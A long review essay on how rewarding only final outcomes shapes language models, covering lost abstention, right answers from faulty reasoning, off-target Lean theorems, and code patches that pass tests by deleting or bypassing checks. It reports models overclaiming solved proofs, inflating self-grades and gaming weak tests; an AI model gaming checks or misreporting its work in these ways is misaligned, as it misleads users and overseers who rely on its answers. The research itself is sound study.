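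In one of the original problems, a set of consecutive positive integers starting with 1 is written on a blackboard, and someone erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start with 1. A model that had gone through standard training assumed, for no good reason, that there were 18 numbers, and answered 37. The numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 do have the required average, but so do the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7. A user who checked every line of the calculation would find no mistake in it, because the error is the assumption that there were 18 numbers.

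Shi and colleagues trained four models with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already followed instructions. (The number before each B is billions of parameters.) Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. In the standard training, all the problems were answerable, so the reward for "I don't know" was always 0.

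Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Some of the other relative declines exceeded 80%. Standard training mostly removed an already weak tendency to abstain, since each model's average rate across the three sets was between 0% and 20% before training.

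The researchers then replaced 10% of the data with unanswerable problems and repeated the training. Each cell below shows the result of standard training, then the result with the 10% mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and SUM is the researchers' own set of altered problems. The last column is an average over five sets of answerable maths problems, calculated from the published scores.

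| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, SelfAware | Abstained, SUM | Accuracy, answerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |

Both versions used the same models, algorithm and kind of outcome-based reward, and they ended up about equally good at mathematics. A general increase in ability therefore cannot explain why one version hardly ever abstained. The cause was that its training never rewarded abstaining. Outcome-based training in itself did not make the models guess, because it also taught three of the four to abstain once "I don't know" was sometimes the right answer.

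The fall under standard training was much steeper than the small average fall in admitted failures that Feng and colleagues found with their arithmetic puzzle. A plausible reason is that a guess at a maths answer is sometimes right, so training can reinforce guessing, whereas a failed puzzle earned no reward whether or not the model admitted the failure.

Accuracy fell by two to four percentage points on average. The largest single drop was ten points, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of 40 competition problems, and that model had barely learned to abstain. Its abstention rate jumped to about 90% only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Other models lost more accuracy when the share of unanswerable problems was larger. With half the data unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped from about 55% to 45%.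 These scores do not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions on problems the model could have solved.

That matters for the SelfAware results, the most striking in the table. Because the training contained only mathematics, Shi and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all 1,032 SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable, and all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than a maths problem would have scored 100% on SelfAware.

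The study has other limitations. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers counted an abstention only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing condition in its own words would have counted as guessing. Some of the responses that replaced "I don't know" may therefore have been abstentions in other words, and some may have been gibberish. Two authors also checked a random sample of o3-mini's altered problems by hand and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable, with only moderate agreement. On the rest, training may have penalized correct answers. This mainly affects the training data, since people had verified the 246 problems in the SUM test.

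### Which stage of training reduces abstention

Commercial chat models go through several kinds of training before developers reward them for right answers, and some of these might teach a more robust kind of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Their test, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events too recent for the model to know about, or leave out necessary details. The main measure is how often the model abstains when it should. Any clear expression of doubt or request for clarification counts, so the model doesn't need to use a particular phrase. Another language model marks the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of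 the time.

Developers build the Tülu models from a Llama 3.1 base model in three stages. They first fine-tune it on worked examples, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and finally train it with verifiable rewards for mathematics and for following checkable instructions. Abstention tended to improve through the first two stages on most kinds of question, then got worse after the third. Kirichenko and colleagues found this pattern in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers has too much influence on how the model handles uncertainty.

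This evidence is valuable because it comes from a realistic sequence of training stages and compares each model with its own earlier version. It also shows that the verifiable reward is not the only cause of reduced abstention. On questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, abstention dropped sharply during the first stage, when the model was only imitating examples. Kirichenko and colleagues think the examples may have contained too few questions of this type. The second stage, which also favours some final responses over others, generally improved abstention. Whether such training reduces abstention seems to depend on whether abstention is ever the preferred response.

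AbstentionBench also compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained for. They often filled in missing context themselves, and their reasoning frequently expressed doubts that were left out of the final answer.

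Both of these models learned to reason by imitating text written by stronger models, not by being rewarded for their own answers, so the comparison doesn't directly test reinforcement learning, though it is widely taken as evidence about it. The models may have picked up the habit from teachers that had been rewarded for correctness, but the comparison can't establish that. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

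A newer comparison, published in September 2026, covers more model families. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tested reasoning models from six families alongside their instruction-tuned counterparts. They warned every model that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. Overall, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training harmed abstention. Their statistical test supports a weaker claim, because it compares the gap between the two skills, which would also widen if reasoning training improved answers and left abstention unchanged.

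They also examined the models' reasoning. On unanswerable questions, the models needed at most about a quarter of it to identify the missing information, but then kept reasoning. So at least some of the wrong answers came after the model had already written down the reason to abstain.

Long reasoning itself may be part of the problem, whatever reward produced it. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), its accuracy rose while abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and fell on another. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compared 13 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves each model's training unchanged. Its questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the unanswerable ones concern features added after the models' information ends. When the models had to answer from memory, turning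 reasoning on reduced correct abstentions by 14 percentage points on average. The decrease was statistically significant for eight models, and no model showed a significant increase. When the models could consult older wiki pages, the average effect almost vanished.

In many cases where models stopped abstaining, they made a different error, which Thakur and colleagues call a premise denial. When asked about copper horse armour, a new item in a game, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The item does exist, and the model had no basis for denying it. A player who had the armour would notice the error at once, but another program that relied on the answer might not detect it.

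### Rewards for stating confidence honestly

The simplest remedy is the one Shi and colleagues used, which is to include questions whose right answer is "I don't know". Another is to reward the model for judging how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give each answer with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Writing $a=1$ for a correct answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

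$$a-(q-a)^2.$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and the same answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so for any given answer the model does best by stating that chance. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a bad answer just to be certain that it is wrong.

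That property is easy to lose. If the penalty were instead the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, another standard way of scoring forecasts, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score higher, at 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require two paragraphs of supporting text. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, but kept the original answers in the answer key. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

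| | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward improved calibration on the training task, mainly because the model was very overconfident at first and then became right more often. It made calibration worse on other tasks. On the original task, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reflect on its uncertainty before giving a number helped very little (0.34 instead of 0.37), so most of the improvement came from the combined reward.

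On unfamiliar tasks, though, the stated confidence was still about 21 points off on average. In a similar experiment with mathematics, the best-calibrated version also lost accuracy on other subjects, scoring 43.8% compared with 47.8% for the untrained model. That version was first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, and Damani and colleagues think this preliminary training may have made it forget things. A confidence score makes an error visible only if somebody looks at the score. The model still answers every time, so the user or the surrounding software has to decide which answers to discard.

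Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to address the reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap. Their reward is

$$0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in its tenth sentence. If it writes 40 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12, it earns about 0.92. This combines outcome-based training with a modest process-based element.

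They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved in all four. The average improvement is given as 14.7% in the abstract and as 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main text. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three percentage points. But a plain reward for correctness, applied to the same data, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only two points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct. The special reward's clearest contribution was to shorten reasoning by 44% on average. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, including unanswerable questions seems to have mattered more than the exact form of the reward.

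### Models that decline too much

A model can score perfectly on unanswerable questions by declining everything, so it also needs to be scored on answerable ones. The Minecraft test that Thakur and colleagues published in October 2026 has 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones, written by the same procedure so that the wording offers few clues about which are which. The models tested include three that researchers had trained specifically to abstain.

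With access to the older wiki pages, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version trained on preferences to answer only from supplied documents, abstained on 89.3%. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and accuracy on the answerable questions dropped from 49.1% to 22.7%. It was also not good at choosing which questions to decline. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions on which Trust-Align 3B abstained, not much below its overall average. The 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

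Abstain-R1 3B, trained with reinforcement learning, did better. It correctly abstained 87.7% of the time and still attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions, with an accuracy of 44.9%. But when Thakur and colleagues gave the original model the same special prompt, it correctly abstained 75.7% of the time and attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions, so much of the gain came from the prompt. They conclude that this kind of training moves a model along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving that trade-off. The test is somewhat unfair to all three models. Trust-Align's training discouraged answers from memory, which the test allows, and Abstain-R1 wasn't trained with supplied documents.

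Some ordinary models manage a better balance without special training. The table gives a selection from the 27 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Correct abstentions, from memory | Correct abstentions, with wiki pages | Answerable questions attempted, with wiki pages | Accuracy on answerable questions, with wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 6.0% | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
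| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 0.5% | 15.6% | 99.9% | 76.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B are almost equally accurate on answerable questions, but one abstains correctly more than four times as often as the other when given the wiki pages. Qwen3.5 models often deny that the new item exists, which Thakur and colleagues count as a failure to abstain. A more lenient rule that accepted these denials would raise their scores considerably.

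Among the 27 models, neither the newer nor the larger ones correctly abstained significantly more often, although among those with published weights, the larger models were more accurate. The 27 do not include the strongest models of late 2026. Some of those may well do better, since Artificial Analysis lists a low share of wrong answers for Gemini 4. But the questions in that test all have answers, and a model that abstains when it cannot recall a fact may still try to answer a question that omits necessary information.

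## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning in mathematics

Models trained only on answerable problems learned to give answers to problems that had none. On ordinary problems, a model can fail more subtly by reaching the right final answer through wrong working. Checking only the final answer doesn't catch this error. Wrong working doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, but it harms a pupil learning the method and anyone who reuses it with different figures.

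Suppose Tom lives 6 km from his office and cycles there and back five days a week. How far does he cycle in a week? The answer is 60 km, and a model might reach it like this:

> Tom cycles 6 km a day. There are 10 working days in a week. So he cycles 6 × 10 = 60 km.

The first step leaves out the journey home, which halves the distance, and the second counts ten working days in the week instead of five. The mistakes cancel, so the answer of 60 matches the key, and outcome-based training makes the whole solution more likely, including both errors. If the question had asked how far Tom cycles in a day, the same reasoning would have given 6 km instead of 12, and the answer would have been marked wrong. So answer rewards discourage bad reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer.

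### Rewarding answers or steps

The most direct comparison of process-based and outcome-based training is *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step. In the outcome-based version, the model was given only five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them, and repeated this for five rounds.

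The study measured the share of test problems with a wrong final answer and the *trace error*, which is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Two human annotators looked for such steps in 200 right-answer solutions from each trained model. If a solution is accepted whenever its final answer matches the answer key, trace error is the chance that an accepted solution contains a wrong step.

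At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Their outcome reward model was trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Their process reward model was trained on annotators' judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. The last column of the table is the quiet rate, calculated from the other two columns.

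| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step among right answers | Right answer with a faulty step, out of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Majority vote* | | | |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | 20.2% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Answer rewards only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| *Selection by outcome reward model* | | | |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
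| Imitation, then answer rewards | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Answer rewards only | 16.6% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| Outcome-reward-model rewards only | 13.8% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome-reward-model rewards | 12.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| *Selection by process reward model* | | | |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Imitation, then process-reward-model rewards | 12.9% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

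A model trained only by imitation and one trained only on answer rewards gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one trained on answer rewards reached right answers through faulty steps far more often. Both started from the same model, so greater ability cannot explain the gap, and the kind of feedback probably does. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The answer-reward model's 19.8% rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers is the average of 7.9%, which counts only the solutions that both annotators faulted, and 31.7%, which counts those that either did.

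Some of the faults were closer to nonsense than to mistakes that cancel out. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer.

It is much less clear that answer rewards made the reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues did not report trace error for the starting model, and they mention that solutions from the early rounds contained many faulty steps, so 19.8% may even be an improvement. When they added answer rewards to a model that had already imitated human solutions, trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. With the outcome reward model selecting solutions, adding answer rewards slightly lowered trace error. Imitating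 human solutions seems to have given the model good habits that answer rewards alone did not, and later answer rewards did little to undo them.

Training on final answers can also bring some of the benefits of process-based training indirectly. The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, but its judgements matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was an easier task for the model than working out the final answer. Using this model's scores as the reward, instead of the answer key, reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any imitation of human solutions. They warn that this may not carry over to other fields. In maths a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might earn more reward by manipulating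 its users.

### Whether answer rewards improve reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding right answers also makes sound reasoning more common. It responds to Yang Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after such training using *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only made models quicker to find solutions they could already reach.

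Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning.) If $m$ of $n$ attempts are successes, both measures use the formula

$$1-\binom{n-m}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

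Suppose four of ten attempts have the right answer but only one of those four has sound reasoning. Then Pass@5 is $1-6/252$, or about 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is $1-126/252$, or 50%.

One competition problem involved a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The untrained model reached the right answer, 480, even though it wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and then placed the crossing point away from the origin.

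Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 maths problems. They had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each solution three times because reading thousands of long solutions by hand was impractical. They scored the models on CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both correct reasoning and a correct answer. On the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, a US competition with whole-number answers, DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it appeared after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems, and DAPO-Qwen-32B showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

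They also proved a theorem about GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the average for the same question. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances that sound and unsound reasoning lead to the right answer. With many attempts per question, the average scores are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

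for sound and unsound attempts respectively, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training therefore favours sound reasoning on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail if a model has picked up a bad habit that happens to give right answers.

Even when the condition holds, unsound attempts that reach the right answer can become more common. The theorem averages over all unsound attempts, but these ones earn the full reward. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound ($p=0.3$), and the right answer is reached by 90% of sound attempts ($\alpha=0.9$) and 20% of unsound ones ($\beta=0.2$). Out of 100 attempts, 27 are sound with the right answer, 14 are unsound with the right answer, and 59 have the wrong answer. An ideal optimiser that removed every wrong answer would end with about 66 sound attempts and 34 unsound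 ones per 100. Sound attempts would more than double, in line with the theorem, but so would unsound attempts with the right answer, which would still make up about a third of all right answers.

Real training did better than this. When Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily on the training questions, which means trace error fell, though slowly. After 180 training steps, the model was getting nearly all the easier questions right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

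These results depend on the judge's accuracy, and Wen and colleagues name this dependence as a key limitation. Three verdicts from one model are likely to miss the same errors. The judge's instructions also counted missing steps as errors, so a terse solution from the untrained model could fail where a longer one from the trained model passed. The researchers checked some verdicts by hand, but concentrated on the untrained model's flawed solutions. Those checks are better evidence of whether the errors the judge flagged were real than of what it missed in the trained model's work. The main comparison also involved only one pair of models.

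The findings are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues, because rewarding correct answers can improve a raw model's reasoning and still leave more faulty steps than training it to imitate good solutions would.

### Models that wrote bad proofs

Many mathematical problems test the reasoning itself, and may have no final number to check. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and experts with olympiad experience graded the results. By then the leading models had effectively solved GSM8K and rivalled top human competitors in contests graded by final answer.

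Their proofs were far worse. Out of 42 points, an updated DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

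Petrov and colleagues attribute some of the faults to training on final answers. Developers often tell models to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked for a proof. QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfied a condition, but then boxed only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which may well earn full marks when only the final number is graded. These explanations are plausible, but Petrov and colleagues did not compare any model before and after answer-based training. Olympiad proofs are also harder than the numerical contests, so the drop in scores does not measure how often right answers come from bad reasoning.

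The researchers also tried replacing the human graders with AI. The human experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. o4-mini's grades were closer to the experts' overall, but it favoured OpenAI's models. A developer who used o3-mini's grades as a reward would have reinforced many invalid proofs, even though the grader was given the full reasoning and a correct solution for comparison.

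Models have since far surpassed these scores. An advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in computer-checked mathematics, called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These achievements do not show how much of the improvement came from different rewards.

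### Proofs that a computer checks

Many recent AI proofs are written in Lean. Introduced in 2013, Lean lets mathematicians rewrite proofs as code that a computer can verify, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. A small program called the *kernel* must accept every step. Axiom's AxiomProver, for example, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

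Rewarding a model for proofs that pass the Lean proof checker is still outcome-based training, because the reward depends only on whether the finished proof passes. But Lean checks every step of the proof, so two mistakes can't cancel out and produce a right answer. It would reject Tom's ten-day working week at the line where it appears.

What Lean cannot check is whether the theorem is the one that people wanted. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a faulty version with a complete proof:

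```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p + q = n ∧ (p.Prime ∨ q.Prime) :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, by omega, Or.inl Nat.prime_two⟩
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the theorem requires only one of the two numbers to be prime. The proof takes 2 as the prime and whatever remains as the other number. Every step is valid, but the result has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the result of such a slip as "no noisy failure but a theorem that is true and off target". A developer who let a model translate problems into Lean and rewarded every proof that passed would give this one full reward.

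Machine-checked statements do not always match the intended mathematics. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, the reporter 梦晨 (2026) mentions an audit of five common Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including theorems with no real content and others with counterexamples, all of which had passed machine checking. The article also covers J. L. Nielsen's objection to OpenAI's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which runs to 37,000 lines of Lean. Nielsen argued that one of the two mathematical objects in the disproof lacks properties that the conjecture requires, perhaps because a definition in the code differs from the usual one. The objection, also written partly in Lean, may be mistaken, and settling it takes someone who understands what the definitions are supposed to mean.

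*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, says that the kernel can also have bugs and that AI agents have become very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can recheck a proof with several programs. One of them, con-leche, has a computer-checked proof of consistency, and mathematicians used it to recheck the Riemann hypothesis proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

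Much AI mathematics still reaches readers without these checks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. Because the three withdrawals came after only a day, the true number is probably well above three.

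*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, although about 45% of the collection came with some Lean code. This is weak evidence that the lack of Lean proofs mattered, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. Xena also warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had run those tests systematically.

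## Software patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Few programs are proved correct, so developers mostly rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. A program that passes every test can still fail on other inputs. Researchers who build automatic bug-fixing tools ran into this problem years before language models could write useful code. They call a patch (a change to a program's code) *plausible* if it passes the available tests, and *correct* only if it fixes the bug. A plausible but incorrect patch is a quiet error because the tests, which serve as the checker, don't catch it.

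### Fixing bugs by deleting features

GenProg, RSRepair and AE are repair tools from the early 2010s that do not use language models. They try many changes to a faulty program and keep those that pass the tests. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in widely used software such as the PHP interpreter. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tools' patches and worked out what each passing patch did.

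| Tool | Patches examined | Gave the right output on the test inputs | Correct | Same effect as a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts plausible patches that amount to deleting one piece of code or making a function or the whole program stop early. For each tool, between 89% and 95% of the plausible patches were wrong. GenProg correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

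Most of the examined patches were not even plausible; they had passed because the original test scripts were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, the usual signal for success, and did not check the image. The PHP scripts ran on the patched interpreter itself and ignored part of the exit code, so a patch that made PHP crash, normally the most visible kind of error, could count as a pass.

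When the tests did check the output, a patch could often pass easily by deleting code. Typically, one test used a feature in the way that triggered the bug and no other test used that feature, so removing it made the tests pass. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A human developer would be unlikely to do this, since people know what a program is for and want it to keep working. Tests that are good enough for human developers can therefore be too weak for an automatic search for patches.

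Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3. None of the other tools did better on either count.

They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced no patches. Only the tests and their scripts had changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that weak tests were letting hidden errors through. But the better tests only eliminated wrong patches and did not lead to correct ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch. A later tool could in principle build correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those patches were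 among the changes GenProg could make.

### More tests, lower scores

Early benchmarks for language models had similar weaknesses. HumanEval, the set of programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues used to study repeated attempts, has an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1. They had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs, altered those automatically to produce many more, and compared the output of each model's code with that of a reference solution. The extra tests lowered the scores of 26 models, and the largest drop was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had.

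One problem asks for the distinct elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's answer was essentially this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The bug in this function is an ordinary mistake rather than reward hacking. The first line sorts the shared elements, and the second turns them back into a set, which does not keep their order. Python happens to list a small set such as 2 and 3 in order, so the original tests passed. With 1, 6 and 8 in both lists, the function returns 8, 1, 6.

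With the added tests, two openly available models that had looked no better than ChatGPT overtook it. Undetected errors had therefore inflated the models' scores and distorted the comparison between them.

### Issues that count as solved

SWE-bench is closer to a programmer's daily work. Each task gives a model an *issue*, such as a bug report, from a real Python project and asks for a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote or changed when they fixed the issue. Its most popular version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that hired developers screened for unfair tests. The model does not see the tests while it works, so it cannot write code that recognises them, which models in some other settings do.

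Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 patches from three AI tools that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for their own fix. When the researchers also ran each project's other tests, except those that only concern coding style, they found that 7.8% of the passing patches had broken something.

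To look for errors that no existing test would catch, the researchers built PatchDiff, which compares the AI tool's patch with the developers' own. It finds functions that lead to the changed code and that the developers' tests already call. It then shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts the model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards those with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%.

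One of them concerns SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a particular setting, SymPy refused to create ordinary points and complained of imaginary coordinates. The two fixes, slightly simplified, look like this:

```python
# The AI tool's patch
if evaluate:
    if any(im(a) for a in coords):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")

# The developers' patch
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
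    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The developers repaired the faulty check, whereas the AI tool's patch skips it whenever the setting is on, which suppresses every real alarm as well as the false one. PatchDiff exposed the error by creating a point with a coordinate that really was imaginary. The patch resembles GenProg's deletions, except that it disables the check only in some circumstances.

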